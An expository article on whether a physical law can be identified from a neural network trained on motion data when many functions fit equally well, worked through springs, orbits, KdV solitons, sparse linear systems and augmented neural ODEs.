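# Can a physical law be read off a trained neural network when many functions fit the same data?

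## What it means to read a law off a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the function's outputs match a set of examples. After training on recordings of a moving physical system, a network can often forecast the motion very accurately. Some researchers also hope to find the law that the system obeys, so they build networks in which one part represents a physical quantity, such as the force between two particles, and examine that part after training. But a good fit is not enough to identify the law, because several different functions can reproduce the same recording, and training produces one of them without showing whether it is the right one.

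### A mass on a spring

A half-kilogram mass sits on a frictionless table, attached to a spring with a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre. Its displacement from the resting point, $x$, is measured in centimetres and is positive when the spring is stretched. The spring's force is proportional to $x$ and points back toward the resting point. Dividing the force by the mass gives an acceleration of $-4x$, so a mass released at $x = 1$ initially accelerates toward the resting point at 4 cm/s².

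A system's state is the set of quantities that determine its future. For the mass on the spring, the state is the pair $(x, v)$ of position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because the mass passes through $x = 0$ in both directions. A vector field is a function that gives the rate of change of the state at every state. For the spring it is $(v, -4x)$, because position changes at the rate $v$ and velocity changes at the rate $-4x$. One can draw the vector field as an arrow at each point of a plane with axes $x$ and $v$. As the mass moves, its state follows the arrows along an ellipse.

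Physicists usually write this law as a single second-order differential equation, $\ddot{x} = -4x$, where the two dots mean the rate of change of a rate of change. It can also be written as a first-order system, $\dot{x} = v$ and $\dot{v} = -4x$, which has the same content but contains only first rates of change. Only the second equation in this system is specific to springs, because $\dot{x} = v$ holds for anything that moves.

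The physicist hopes to find a functional form, which is the function a law expresses, such as "acceleration is proportional to displacement and opposite in direction", not the numbers that represent that function inside a computer. The notation hardly matters. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) define recovering a law as recovering the vector field over a region of states declared in advance. They do not require a unique symbolic expression, since different expressions can define the same field.

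### From a recording to a trained network

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) replace the vector field with a network, which gives a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). The network takes in a state and outputs its rate of change. A solver, a standard numerical routine, starts at a recorded state, evaluates the network there, uses that rate to move the state forward by a short time step, and repeats. With the spring's true field and crude steps of a tenth of a second, the state goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.4)$ and then to $(0.96, -0.8)$. Real solvers use more accurate schemes and estimate their error as they run.

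The solver's path then meets the data. The loss is a single number for the mismatch, commonly the mean squared difference between the computed states and the recorded ones:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \hat{z}(t_i) - z(t_i) \right\|^2,$$

where $z(t_i)$ is the recorded state at time $t_i$ and $\hat{z}(t_i)$ the solver's. Suppose that partway through training the network outputs an acceleration of $-3x$. Half a second after release from 1 cm, the solver puts the mass at 0.65 cm, while the recording has it at 0.54 cm. That one position contributes a squared error of about 0.012. Training then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (Chen and colleagues get these gradients by solving a second differential equation backwards in time) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many repetitions later the loss stops falling.

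None of this requires measuring an acceleration. The network's output matters only through its effect on the path, and only at the states the path passes through.

Norcliffe, Bodnar and colleagues (2020), in *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs*, ran this procedure on a spring with a little drag, whose acceleration is $-1.01x - 0.2v$. They simulated it from 30 random pairs of starting position and velocity, for 10 seconds each, and sampled 100 evenly spaced times. They trained three designs: a plain neural ODE, an augmented one with extra hidden variables that are never compared with data, and a second-order one in which the equation $\dot{x} = v$ is fixed and the network supplies only the acceleration. The second-order design learned fastest, but all three brought the loss to approximately zero. A global minimum is a weight setting with the lowest possible loss, which is zero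 when the data are noise-free and the network is flexible enough. The final loss therefore gave no basis for choosing among the three models.

### Many weight settings, many functions

Global minima are plentiful, for two reasons that have very different consequences for someone looking for a law.

One reason is redundancy in the weights. A small network with two hidden units (the intermediate elements between input and output) can represent the spring's acceleration exactly. Let each unit compute $r(u)$, which equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. Then

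$$-4\,r(x) + 4\,r(-x) = -4x.$$

Exchanging the two units leaves the sum unchanged. So does doubling the weight going into the left-hand unit and halving the weight coming out, which gives $-2\,r(2x) + 4\,r(-x)$. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ equivalent orderings for a layer of $d$ hidden units, which is 479,001,600 for 12 units. Rescaling adds a continuous family of equivalent weights, but only for units like $r$, where multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor.

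Symmetries in a network's weights do not affect a law read from the function the network computes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) strictly defines such a symmetry as a change of weights that leaves the output the same on every possible input, so any graph of the output also stays the same. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, conclude that asking whether data determine the weights is uninformative, and that the question has to be about the function.

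The other reason is that different functions can agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose the only recording is of the frictionless mass after its release from rest at 1 cm. Its motion is $x = \cos 2t$, $v = -2\sin 2t$, so that $x^2 + v^2/4 = 1$ at every moment. Now take any number $c$ and consider the acceleration

$$-4x + c\left(1 - x^2 - \tfrac{v^2}{4}\right).$$

The bracket is zero along the recorded motion, so this law reproduces the recorded path exactly and indefinitely, and every value of $c$ gives zero loss. But with $c = 2$, a mass placed at rest on an unstretched spring would start accelerating on its own at 2 cm/s², and a mass released from 2 cm would accelerate back at 14 cm/s² instead of the true spring's 8 cm/s². Rearranging the weights cannot turn one of these functions into another. Norcliffe and colleagues suggest that the loss of an augmented neural ODE may have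 infinitely many global minima of this sort, each representing a different function.

### Why the forecast is not enough

The value of $c$ doesn't matter for predicting where that mass will be in an hour, but it usually matters to a scientist, because with $c = 2$ the fitted law contains a push on an unstretched spring that doesn't correspond to anything real. The law may also fail under new conditions. Yuan and Liu point out that agreement with a recorded motion does not establish what the object would do from another position, at another velocity or under an intervention that the recording lacks.

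A law's coefficients also carry physical information. The coefficient in $-4x$ shows that stiffness divided by mass is 4 per second squared, and weighing the mass separately then gives a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, tracked between 9 and 18 charged dust grains per experiment in a plasma. They trained three networks together, one for the force between grains, one for the force from the surroundings and one for drag. Two nearly identical grains at different heights pushed on each other unequally, with one force about twice the other at the shortest separation. The charge on a grain grew as a power of its mass, with an exponent between 0.30 and 0.80 depending on gas pressure, whereas the simplest theory predicts one third. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) presented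 the work as a discovery of new physics. That description depends on the learned functions, because a forecast of the grains' motion would not have contained these findings.

The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the measured accelerations. Yu and colleagues point out that this score tests only the sum of the three forces, so it could be just as high if the networks had divided the sum wrongly. As a stronger test, they inferred each grain's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the interaction force, and checked that the two values agreed.

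### Three things "reading off" can mean

The most direct method is to plot a learned component. For the spring, one holds $v$ at zero, feeds the network values of $x$ from $-1$ to $1$ and looks for a straight line of slope $-4$. This works only if the network is designed with a part whose output is the quantity of interest. The plot can also mislead, because the network returns values even where it had no training data, such as at $x = 5$, and the curve looks no different there. A single plot also shows only one function, so Loman and Baker typically retain 100 to 200 fits from different random starting weights, all of which match the data well, and draw the learned functions on top of each other. A wide spread proves that the data do not determine the function. They caution that a narrow spread is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because the particular network or training method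 may be unable to reach other functions that fit.

One can also fit a formula to the learned component. Yu and colleagues fitted a standard expression for screened electrical repulsion to their learned force and saw systematic deviations, which they attribute to the wakes that flowing ions leave beneath the grains. When there is no candidate expression, symbolic regression can search for a short formula that reproduces the component's outputs from its inputs. Either way, the formula describes the learned component, which may itself be wrong. For example, the spurious spring law with $c = 2$ gives the short formula $-4x + 2 - 2x^2 - v^2/2$, which is false even though it fits the recording exactly.

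Some networks have no component to plot. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position and velocity in 5,000 simulated oscillator series. The researchers then used probes, simple models that predict a known quantity from a network's internal activations, and found traces of three different numerical methods. The best probe scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.84 for the matrix exponential, which computes the next state with one multiplication, and 0.66 and 0.67 for the other two methods.

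A quantity can be readable from the activations without playing any part in the prediction. To test for this, Kantamneni and colleagues overwrote activations with versions rebuilt from each method's quantities. Rebuilding from the matrix exponential's quantities preserved the predictions best, by an order of magnitude, and 18 of 25 models still predicted better than guessing. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, possibly alongside other methods. But the force law still has to be worked out from the matrix. For the spring above and a step of half a second, the matrix has the entries 0.54, 0.42, $-1.68$ and 0.54. The acceleration coefficient appears only as the ratio $-1.68/0.42 = -4$, which a person has to know to calculate.

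### Identifiability and bias

All three kinds of reading assume that there was one function to find. This condition, called functional identifiability, holds when only one function in the allowed class is consistent with ideal, noise-free data. In *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) define a function as identifiable if every choice of the unknowns that yields the same observed outputs contains that same function. Their follow-up, *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026), makes explicit how much ideal data must cover. The outputs must agree over all admissible starting conditions, so for a system like the spring, the data include every combination of position and velocity.

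The spring meets that standard. Loman and colleagues prove that a neural ODE with no known physics in it is identifiable if and only if the observer measures the full state, and recordings from every start would rule out every value of $c$ except zero. But real data are finite and noisy, and a single release from 1 cm is very far from ideal. A function can therefore be identifiable in principle without being determined by the data a given laboratory has.

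When several functions fit the data, the choice among them depends on something other than the data. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) applies his definition to ordinary science, where an astronomer who fits a power law has assumed that functional form instead of exploring all possible curves. For neural networks the usual term is inductive bias. It can be a hard restriction on which functions a network can represent, or what *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a soft bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

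If the spring network's only input is $x$, it cannot represent any law with $c$ different from zero, because each of them needs $v$. The single recording passes through all positions between $-1$ and $1$ cm, so over that range the network can fit perfectly only with $-4x$, which is the right law. But whoever chose the inputs assumed that the force does not depend on velocity, so a plot of the trained network is no evidence for that claim. The loss might reveal a wrong choice of inputs. On a spring with drag, for example, this network's loss would never reach zero, because a force that depends on position alone cannot make the swings die down. On the frictionless recording, the loss cannot test the choice, because the laws with and without velocity fit equally well.

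More data can also rule out candidate functions without the assumption, though usually not all at once. A second recording, of the mass sitting still at $x = 0$, rules out every nonzero $c$. It does not rule out the law obtained by multiplying the extra term by $x^2 + v^2/4$, because the new term is zero on both recordings. Other steps between the measurements and a printed equation can also affect which functions remain possible. These include the use of hidden variables, the architecture of the network, the division of a law into known and learned parts, and the extraction of a formula. Any of them may remove candidate functions, add new ones, or select one by preference.

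## When the observations themselves fit more than one law

The spurious term in the spring law came from the recording rather than the network, so a physicist working with pencil and paper would have faced the same problem. It also arises in cases that look less contrived, since two of the most familiar forces in physics can produce exactly the same motion as each other.

### Two forces, one orbit

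An object moves in a plane around a fixed centre. Under an inverse-square force, such as gravity, its acceleration toward the centre shrinks with the square of the distance $r$. Under a linear spring force, the acceleration grows in proportion to $r$. In units where both accelerations equal 1 at $r = 1$, and with $q$ for the position, the laws are

$$\ddot q = -\frac{q}{r^3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ddot q = -q.$$

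An object that starts at $(1, 0)$ with velocity $(0, 1)$ follows the circle $q = (\cos t, \sin t)$ under both the spring law, $\ddot q = -q$, and the inverse-square law, $\ddot q = -q/r^3$, because $r = 1$ everywhere on the circle. The laws agree only at this radius, and the object never leaves it. At $r = 2$, the acceleration would be 2 under the spring law and 1/4 under the inverse-square law.

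Yuan and Liu use this pair of laws to show that repeating an experiment can average out measurement noise without identifying the law. Both laws predict the same reading in the circular experiment, so choosing between them is no better than chance after any number of repetitions. Averaged over radii from 1 to 2, the squared difference between the two accelerations is about 1.24. A method that must return an acceleration law and has data only from the circular orbit cannot guarantee a squared error below a quarter of this, or 0.31. Returning the average of the two laws guarantees 0.31 without any data.

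Releasing the object from rest at $r = 2$ does distinguish the two laws. After 0.4 time units, the spring law puts the object at radius 1.84 and the inverse-square law puts it at 1.98. If each reading of the radius has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, choosing between the laws after one release gives the wrong answer 24.5% of the time, and choosing after sixteen gives the wrong answer 0.3% of the time. Yuan and Liu calculate that reducing the error to 1% takes 179 releases if the radius is read at time 0.2, but only 3 if it is read at time 0.6.

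A badly chosen release can be as uninformative as the orbit. From a starting radius of about 1.03, the spring force pulls harder at first, and the inverse-square force pulls harder once the object is inside $r = 1$. These differences cancel by time 0.6, when both laws give a radius of 0.851, so an experimenter who reads the radius only at that moment cannot tell which law is true.

A circular orbit at a second radius would also settle the matter, since at $r = 2$ it requires a speed of 2 under the spring law and 0.71 under the inverse-square law. But this only decides between two named candidates. Suppose that the true force is inverse-square and that the recordings cover circles at $r = 1$ and $r = 2$. An inward acceleration of

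$$\frac{1}{r^2} + k\,(r-1)(r-2)$$

fits both circles for every $k$. With $k = 1$ it gives 0.19 at $r = 1.5$, less than half the true 0.44. Yuan and Liu make the same reservation about their release experiment, which separates two laws but would not recover an unrestricted force. They also work out the cost of that harder task when the only assumption is a limit on the size and steepness of the vector field. Even if the experimenter can start the system anywhere and measure its whole state, halving the typical error multiplies the cost by $2^{d+4}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables (plus any controls). For a system with one position and one velocity, the factor is 64.

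When an instrument is uncalibrated, different laws can produce the same readings in every experiment. Suppose a system starts every experiment at $x = 0$ and obeys $\dot x = -x + gu$, where $u$ is a push that the experimenter controls, and the instrument displays $y = cx$ with an unknown gain $c$. The readings then obey $\dot y = -y + cg\,u$, which contains only the product $cg$. A system with $g = 1$ and $c = 1$ gives the same readings as one with $g = 0.8$ and $c = 1.25$, whatever the experimenter does with $u$. The experimenter can find $c$ by holding the system at a known state, such as $x = 1$, and reading the display. A model of the readings predicts them just as well without this calibration, so an error in the physical coefficient $g$ would not show up in its accuracy.

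### A wave that solves two equations

The Korteweg–De Vries (KdV) equation describes long waves in shallow water. With $u(x,t)$ for the height of the wave and subscripts for partial derivatives, it is

$$u_t + 6uu_x + u_{xxx} = 0.$$

One of its solutions is the soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

$$u = \frac{c}{2}\,\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt c}{2}\,(x - ct - x_0)\right).$$

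A soliton of the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation, $u_t + 6uu_x + u_{xxx} = 0$, with speed $c$ has height $c/2$, so taller solitons travel faster. But any shape that moves rigidly at speed $c$ also satisfies the one-way wave equation $u_t + cu_x = 0$, in which height has no effect on speed. Rudy, Brunton and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016), which introduced a method that searches a library of candidate terms for a short equation. Given only one KdV soliton, a preference for short equations selects the wrong law, because the wave equation has one term besides $u_t$ and KdV has two.

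The two equations are members of a continuous family. A soliton of speed $c$ satisfies $6uu_x + u_{xxx} = cu_x$, so it also satisfies

$$u_t + (1-s)\,c\,u_x + s\,(6uu_x + u_{xxx}) = 0$$

for every number $s$. Setting $s = 0$ gives the wave equation and $s = 1$ gives KdV. A second soliton with a different speed removes the freedom. If one has speed 1 and the other speed 5, a single equation for both needs $1 - s = 5(1 - s)$, which holds only for $s = 1$.

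Rudy and colleagues used two solitons of different heights in this way and recovered KdV. Their coefficients were off by about 1% on clean data and by 7% with 1% noise. The two solitons have to go into one fit. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) reports that solitons of speed 5 and speed 1, analysed separately, each gave their own one-way wave equation.

Even a joint fit can include a term from the wrong law. *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021) combined a recording of one soliton with a recording of two, and required both equations to use the same terms. The result was $u_t = -0.083u_x - 5.9uu_x - 0.99u_{xxx}$, which is KdV plus a small $u_x$ term left over from the wave equation. Its error on held-out data was only about 1% higher than that of a fit that let each recording have its own terms, so the mistake barely affected the forecast.

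### The criterion for uniqueness

The spring, the orbit and the soliton are ambiguous for the same reason, and *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion based on it. Let $g$ stand for the inputs that a law may use, such as position and velocity, or $u$ and its derivatives in space. A law is a function $F$ that turns these inputs into the observed rate of change at every recorded point. Let $V$ be the class of functions under consideration, and suppose that adding or subtracting two members of $V$ always gives another member. If $V$ contains a law $F$, then $F$ is the only law in $V$ if and only if no non-zero function $H$ in $V$ satisfies $H(g) = 0$ at every recorded point.

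The proof takes three lines:

1. If a non-zero $H$ in $V$ vanishes on all the data, then $F + H$ is a different member of $V$ and fits just as well, so $F$ is not unique.
2. If there is no such $H$, let $G$ be any member of $V$ that fits. Then $G - F$ belongs to $V$ and vanishes on all the data.
3. Hence $G - F$ is zero everywhere, and $G = F$.

For the spring released from 1 cm, one such $H$ is $1 - x^2 - v^2/4$. For the orbit, $H$ is the difference between the two accelerations, which is zero at $r = 1$. For the soliton, it is $cu_x - 6uu_x - u_{xxx}$. With this criterion, we can check whether the class contains a function that is zero at every recorded point but not everywhere, instead of comparing all possible laws.

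The condition on $V$ excludes some classes that researchers use, such as laws with at most two terms, because the sum of two such laws can have four. In a class like that, the existence of an $H$ no longer proves ambiguity, since $F + H$ may fall outside the class. Prior assumptions may therefore restore uniqueness, but they do not always do so. For example, the wave equation and KdV both have at most two terms on the right-hand side, so a two-term limit still allows both.

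### Larger classes need more data

Scholl and colleagues work out what the criterion requires for several classes. The table lists their conditions and shows how they apply to one complete swing of the frictionless spring, first for laws that may depend on position and velocity, then on position alone.

| Class of laws | Only one law fits if and only if | One swing, inputs $x$ and $v$ | One swing, input $x$ |
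|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no weighted sum of the inputs is zero throughout the data, unless all weights are zero | unique | unique |
| Polynomial or algebraic | no non-zero polynomial in the inputs is zero throughout | not unique | unique |
| Analytic | no non-zero analytic function of the inputs is zero throughout | not unique | unique |
| Continuous or smooth | the data come arbitrarily close to every combination of input values | not unique | not unique |

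In the linear class, one swing determines the law because $x = \cos 2t$ and $v = -2\sin 2t$ are not multiples of each other. The circular orbit fails this condition if the law may use velocity. On the circle, the velocity is the position turned through a right angle, so the acceleration $(-v_y, v_x)$ fits as well as $-q$ does. A magnetic force on a charged particle has this form, so the orbit could be produced by a spring, a gravitating body or a magnetic field.

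Polynomials include $1 - x^2 - v^2/4$, so the spring's law is no longer unique at the second row. Algebraic functions, which also include roots and quotients of polynomials, need the same condition. Analytic functions are those that match their own Taylor series near every point, such as sines, exponentials and polynomials. An analytic function that is zero on a small patch is zero everywhere, so for this class the data only need to fill some region of the input space, however small. With position as the only input, the interval from $-1$ to $1$ cm is such a region, so the swing determines the law even at 5 cm.

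Continuous functions have no such rigidity, because they can be zero over a large region and then rise. With $r(u)$ again equal to $u$ for positive $u$ and zero otherwise, three hidden units can form the bump

$$r(x-3) - 2\,r(x-3.5) + r(x-4),$$

which is zero everywhere except between 3 and 4 cm, where it rises to 0.5. Adding it to $-4x$ gives a law that agrees with the true spring in every experiment that stays within 3 cm. Networks built from units like $r$ therefore belong in the bottom row of the table. A network built from smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent is analytic in the strict sense, but it can imitate a bump as closely as one likes, so the rigidity of its class gives little practical protection. The demand on data grows down the table because each step admits more functions that could be zero on the data and non-zero elsewhere.

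Whether only one law fits also depends on which inputs the researcher includes. Scholl and colleagues take the function $u = (x + 2t)e^t$, which solves $u_t = u + 2u_x$. With $u$ and $u_x$ as inputs, this is the only analytic law that fits. But $u_{xx}$ is zero for this function, so if the researcher adds it as an input, $u_t = u + 2u_x + c\,u_{xx}$ fits for any constant $c$.

### How much one path can cover

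No pendulum or planet visits every combination of position and velocity, but a single recording can still be enough to identify a system's law. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) proves when this is possible for a bounded region of states. An infinitely long, noise-free recording can single out the law among all continuous laws if and only if some path of the system comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region. Chaotic systems can have such paths.

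Even among analytic laws, no finite number of recordings determines the law of the frictionless spring, because the spring conserves $E = x^2 + v^2/4$, which is proportional to its energy. A release from 1 cm keeps $E$ at 1, so $1 - E$ is zero on the whole recording, and adding a multiple of it to the law doesn't change the fit. Each further release needs only one more factor. For releases from 1 cm and 2 cm, the product $(1 - E)(4 - E)$ is zero on both recordings.

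Drag changes the answer because the path of a damped spring is a spiral in the plane of position and velocity. Shumaylov and colleagues show that an analytic function that vanishes along such a spiral must be zero everywhere. The spiral crosses every straight line through the origin infinitely often, at points that crowd together near the centre, and an analytic function with such crowded zeros on a line must be zero along that line. One perfect recording of the damped spring that Norcliffe and colleagues simulated would therefore single out its law among analytic laws, but their actual recordings were far from perfect because they were short and sampled at intervals.

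Shumaylov and colleagues also prove that one path determines the Lorenz system among analytic laws. The Lorenz system is a chaotic model with three variables, and its path settles onto a set with a dimension of about 2.06, where any dimension above 2 is enough for the result. In their simulations, models began to predict well outside their training data at the point where the simulated system became chaotic. They suggest that the popularity of chaotic systems as benchmarks has hidden the problem of several laws fitting the same observations. If so, a method's success on the Lorenz system is weak evidence that it would find the right law for a planet, whose motion conserves energy. They add that a method may still recover the laws of non-chaotic systems in practice if it searches a restricted set of laws or has many more recordings.

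### Sparse linear systems

The top row of the table covers linear systems $\dot x = Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix of coefficients. Earlier work proved that a single complete recording determines almost every $A$. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that "almost every" assumes a matrix with few or no zeros. Many real systems are sparse, meaning that each variable depends on only a few others, so most entries of $A$ are zero.

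A small case shows what goes wrong. Suppose that

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 0, \qquad \dot x_3 = 0,$$

and that a recording starts with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 2$. Neither changes, so $x_3 - 2x_2$ is zero throughout, and any multiple of it can enter the first equation. Adding half of it gives $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_3/2$. This equation fits perfectly and is just as short as the true one, but it names the wrong variable as the influence on $x_1$. Other starting values only change the ratio between $x_2$ and $x_3$, so every single recording of this system is ambiguous. Two recordings with different ratios would resolve it.

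Casolo and colleagues calculate how often a system is unidentifiable when its matrix is random, with $n$ rows and each entry zero with probability $p$. Two rows of zeros are enough to make the system unidentifiable from any single recording. A given row is all zeros with probability $\rho = p^n$, so the matrix has no such row with probability $(1-\rho)^n$ and exactly one with probability $n\rho(1-\rho)^{n-1}$. Subtracting both from 1 gives a lower bound on the share of unidentifiable systems. For ten variables, the bound is 29% when 80% of the entries are zero on average, and 91% when 90% are. Large systems have a sharp threshold at $p = 1 - \ln(n)/n$, above which nearly all are unidentifiable. Real networks can exceed this threshold. In a gene network of the poplar *Populus trichocarpa* with 1,690 genes, the share of zeros is about 0.997 and the threshold is 0.996.

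They then tested whether the built-in biases of learning methods overcome this problem. They simulated systems with 3 to 50 variables and fitted them with neural ODEs and with SINDy, a method that fits a weighted sum of candidate terms and sets small weights to zero. To exclude failures of training, they kept only the fits that reproduced the recording well. Even among these, the sparser the true system was, the more often both methods were wrong about which variables influence which. SINDy did better on small systems with almost no connections, where setting weights to zero happens to give the right answer.

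### Testing a data set for ambiguity

A researcher can use the criterion to test whether a law is unique before trusting a fitted equation. For linear laws, Scholl and colleagues put the inputs into a matrix, with one column for each input and one row for each recorded point, and compute its smallest singular value. This value measures how close a weighted sum of the columns can come to zero when the squared weights add up to 1. If it is zero, some weighted sum is zero at every recorded point, so the law is not unique.

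In practice, the derivatives come from differences between neighbouring measurements, and their errors can hide an exact relation. For $u = e^{x-3t}$, the columns $u$ and $u_x$ are identical, so both $u_t = -3u$ and $u_t = -3u_x$ hold. On a grid of 60,000 points, however, a simple difference formula gave a smallest singular value of 10 instead of zero. Scholl and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with increasingly accurate difference formulas. They conclude that the relation is real and the law ambiguous if the value falls exponentially toward zero, and that the columns are independent if it levels off.

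The same test covers polynomial laws if the matrix has a column for every product of inputs up to a chosen degree. On a KdV soliton of speed 1, the value did not decay in the linear version, so the one-way wave equation is the only linear law that fits that recording. When products of two inputs were included, the value did decay, so other equations also fit. The test shows this without requiring anyone to know that KdV is one of them.

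For analytic laws, the test for uniqueness uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each input changes with time and position. If the Jacobian has full rank at a single point, meaning that the inputs vary independently there, the data fill a small region around that point and the law is unique. If it lacks full rank everywhere, that alone doesn't settle whether the law is unique, unless the recorded function is algebraic and the question concerns algebraic laws. The test needs at least as many coordinates as inputs. A soliton recording has two coordinates, time and position, but KdV needs three inputs, $u$, $u_x$ and $u_{xxx}$, so the test cannot show that KdV is the only law that fits the recording.

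### What noise does to the verdict

These tests assume clean data, but taking derivatives amplifies noise. If heights are measured at points 0.1 apart with errors of up to 0.01, the simplest centred formulas can be off by 0.1 for $u_x$ and by 30 for $u_{xxx}$. Closer spacing makes the formulas more accurate on clean data but amplifies the noise further.

Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, derive thresholds that account for noise. The thresholds apply to the ratio of the smallest singular value to the largest, and they rely on a theorem that an error matrix of size $\epsilon$ can shift any singular value by at most $\epsilon$. If the law is ambiguous, the true smallest value is zero, so the noisy ratio cannot exceed $\epsilon/(\sigma - \epsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the true largest value. If $\sigma = 100$ and $\epsilon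 = 1$, the limit is about 0.01, so an observed ratio of 0.05 rules out ambiguity. If $\epsilon = 10$, the limit is about 0.11, and the same ratio no longer rules it out. A matching lower limit can rule out uniqueness. When the ratio is consistent with both possibilities, the data cannot determine whether the law is unique.

In simulations, the linear test recognised unique laws at every noise level below $10^{-1}$, measured relative to the size of the signal. It recognised ambiguous laws only up to about $10^{-5}$, even with accurate difference formulas. For the Jacobian test, which needs further derivatives, the limits were $10^{-6}$ for unique laws and $10^{-9}$ for ambiguous ones. The asymmetry arises because even a tiny disturbance raises a singular value of exactly zero. Laboratory data rarely come close to a precision of one part in 100,000, so a researcher who finds no sign of ambiguity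 in them learns very little unless the test positively confirms uniqueness. The thresholds also depend on quantities such as $\sigma$, which the researcher has to estimate from the same noisy data.

### Which law a method returns

When several laws fit the observations, a method still returns one of them. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) studies symbolic networks, which are built from fractions of polynomials and chosen functions such as sines, so that the trained network can be written as a formula. A penalty added to the loss favours simple formulas. The paper proves that, as the measurements become complete and noise-free, the method recovers a law with the lowest penalty among those that fit, provided the network can express at least one law consistent with the physical model. It recovers the true law if a separate identifiability condition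 also holds.

The soliton shows how much depends on that condition. A common penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which for the family of equations above, with $s$ between 0 and 1, is $(1-s)c + 7s$. For a soliton of speed 1, the penalty is lowest at $s = 0$, which gives the wave equation. For a soliton of speed 9, it is lowest at $s = 1$, which gives KdV, with a penalty of 7 compared with 9 for the wave equation. The law selected therefore depends on the speed, and therefore the height, of the recorded wave. Changing the units of length can also reverse the choice.

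## Hidden variables that give one motion infinitely many equations

Recordings often leave out part of a system's state. A camera, for example, records positions but not velocities. An augmented neural ODE (ANODE), introduced in *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019), can fill the gap with hidden variables that it computes alongside the observed ones. The extra variables let a neural ODE produce motions that it otherwise couldn't, but they also let many different equations produce the same motion.

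### Why position alone is not enough

A neural ODE whose only variable is $x$ assigns one velocity to each position, so it cannot represent the swinging mass on a spring. Dupont and colleagues proved a similar limit with a simpler task, in which the equation must move one point from $-1$ to $1$ and another from $1$ to $-1$ in the same time. The points would have to meet on the line, but the equation would then give both the same velocity, so they could not pass each other. A neural ODE trained on this task sent both points to zero, which gives the lowest mean squared error possible when the points cannot cross.

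Adding a hidden variable $a$ lets the points pass each other without meeting. Suppose both start with $a = 0$ and follow the rotation $\dot x = -\pi a$, $\dot a = \pi x$. After one time unit, they have swapped places. Halfway through, both are at $x = 0$, but one has $a = 1$ and the other has $a = -1$.

Norcliffe and colleagues showed that a hidden variable $a$, besides providing space, can carry the same information as velocity, so that two first-order equations produce second-order motion. The obvious way to do this is $\dot x = a$, which makes $a$ the velocity, but an ANODE trained on positions can reach zero loss with a different equation.

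### Which pairs of equations give the right motion

Consider a model with one position and one hidden variable,

$$\dot x = F(x, a), \qquad \dot a = G(x, a),$$

where a network supplies both functions. Let the true acceleration be $f(x, v)$, a function of position and velocity. Proposition 5.1 in the paper by Norcliffe and colleagues gives the general form of the pairs that obey this law. With subscripts for partial derivatives, the derivation is short:

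1. The chain rule gives $\ddot x = F_x\,\dot x + F_a\,\dot a$.
2. Substituting the model's own equations gives $\ddot x = F_x F + F_a G$.
3. The model's velocity is $F$, so the acceleration has to equal $f(x, F)$.
4. Solving for $G$ gives

$$G = \frac{f(x, F) - F_x F}{F_a}.$$

The last step needs $F_a \neq 0$, which means the velocity must change with the hidden variable. Apart from that, $F$ can be any smooth function that gives the right starting velocity. For the frictionless spring with $\ddot x = -4x$, choosing $F = a$ gives $G = -4x$, and choosing $F = 2a$ gives $G = -2x$. Choosing $F = a + a^3$ gives $G = -4x/(1 + 3a^2)$. This does not look like a spring equation, but the position still obeys $\ddot x = -4x$.

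With several positions, $F_a$ becomes a matrix, and the division becomes multiplication by its left inverse. Norcliffe and colleagues point out that a model may then need fewer hidden variables than positions. They fitted a recording of motion in a plane with a single hidden variable, whose path resembled neither component of the velocity. A single recording is an easy case, though, because it is only one curve. Two independent oscillators started from arbitrary positions and velocities need four variables in total.

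### Changing the equations without changing the motion

Proposition 5.2 starts from a pair $F$, $G$ that already works and adds a function of position, $\varphi(x)$, to $F$. The formula above then gives the corrected partner:

$$\tilde F = F + \varphi, \qquad \tilde G = \frac{f(x, F + \varphi) - (F_x + \varphi')(F + \varphi)}{F_a}.$$

The denominator stays the same because $\varphi$ does not depend on $a$. By construction, the new pair also obeys $\ddot x = f(x, \dot x)$. For a smooth law, this equation has only one solution for each starting position and velocity, so the visible motion is unchanged as long as the starting velocity is. That velocity was $F(x_0, a_0)$ and is now $F(x_0, a_0) + \varphi(x_0)$, which gives the condition

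$$\varphi(x_0) = 0.$$

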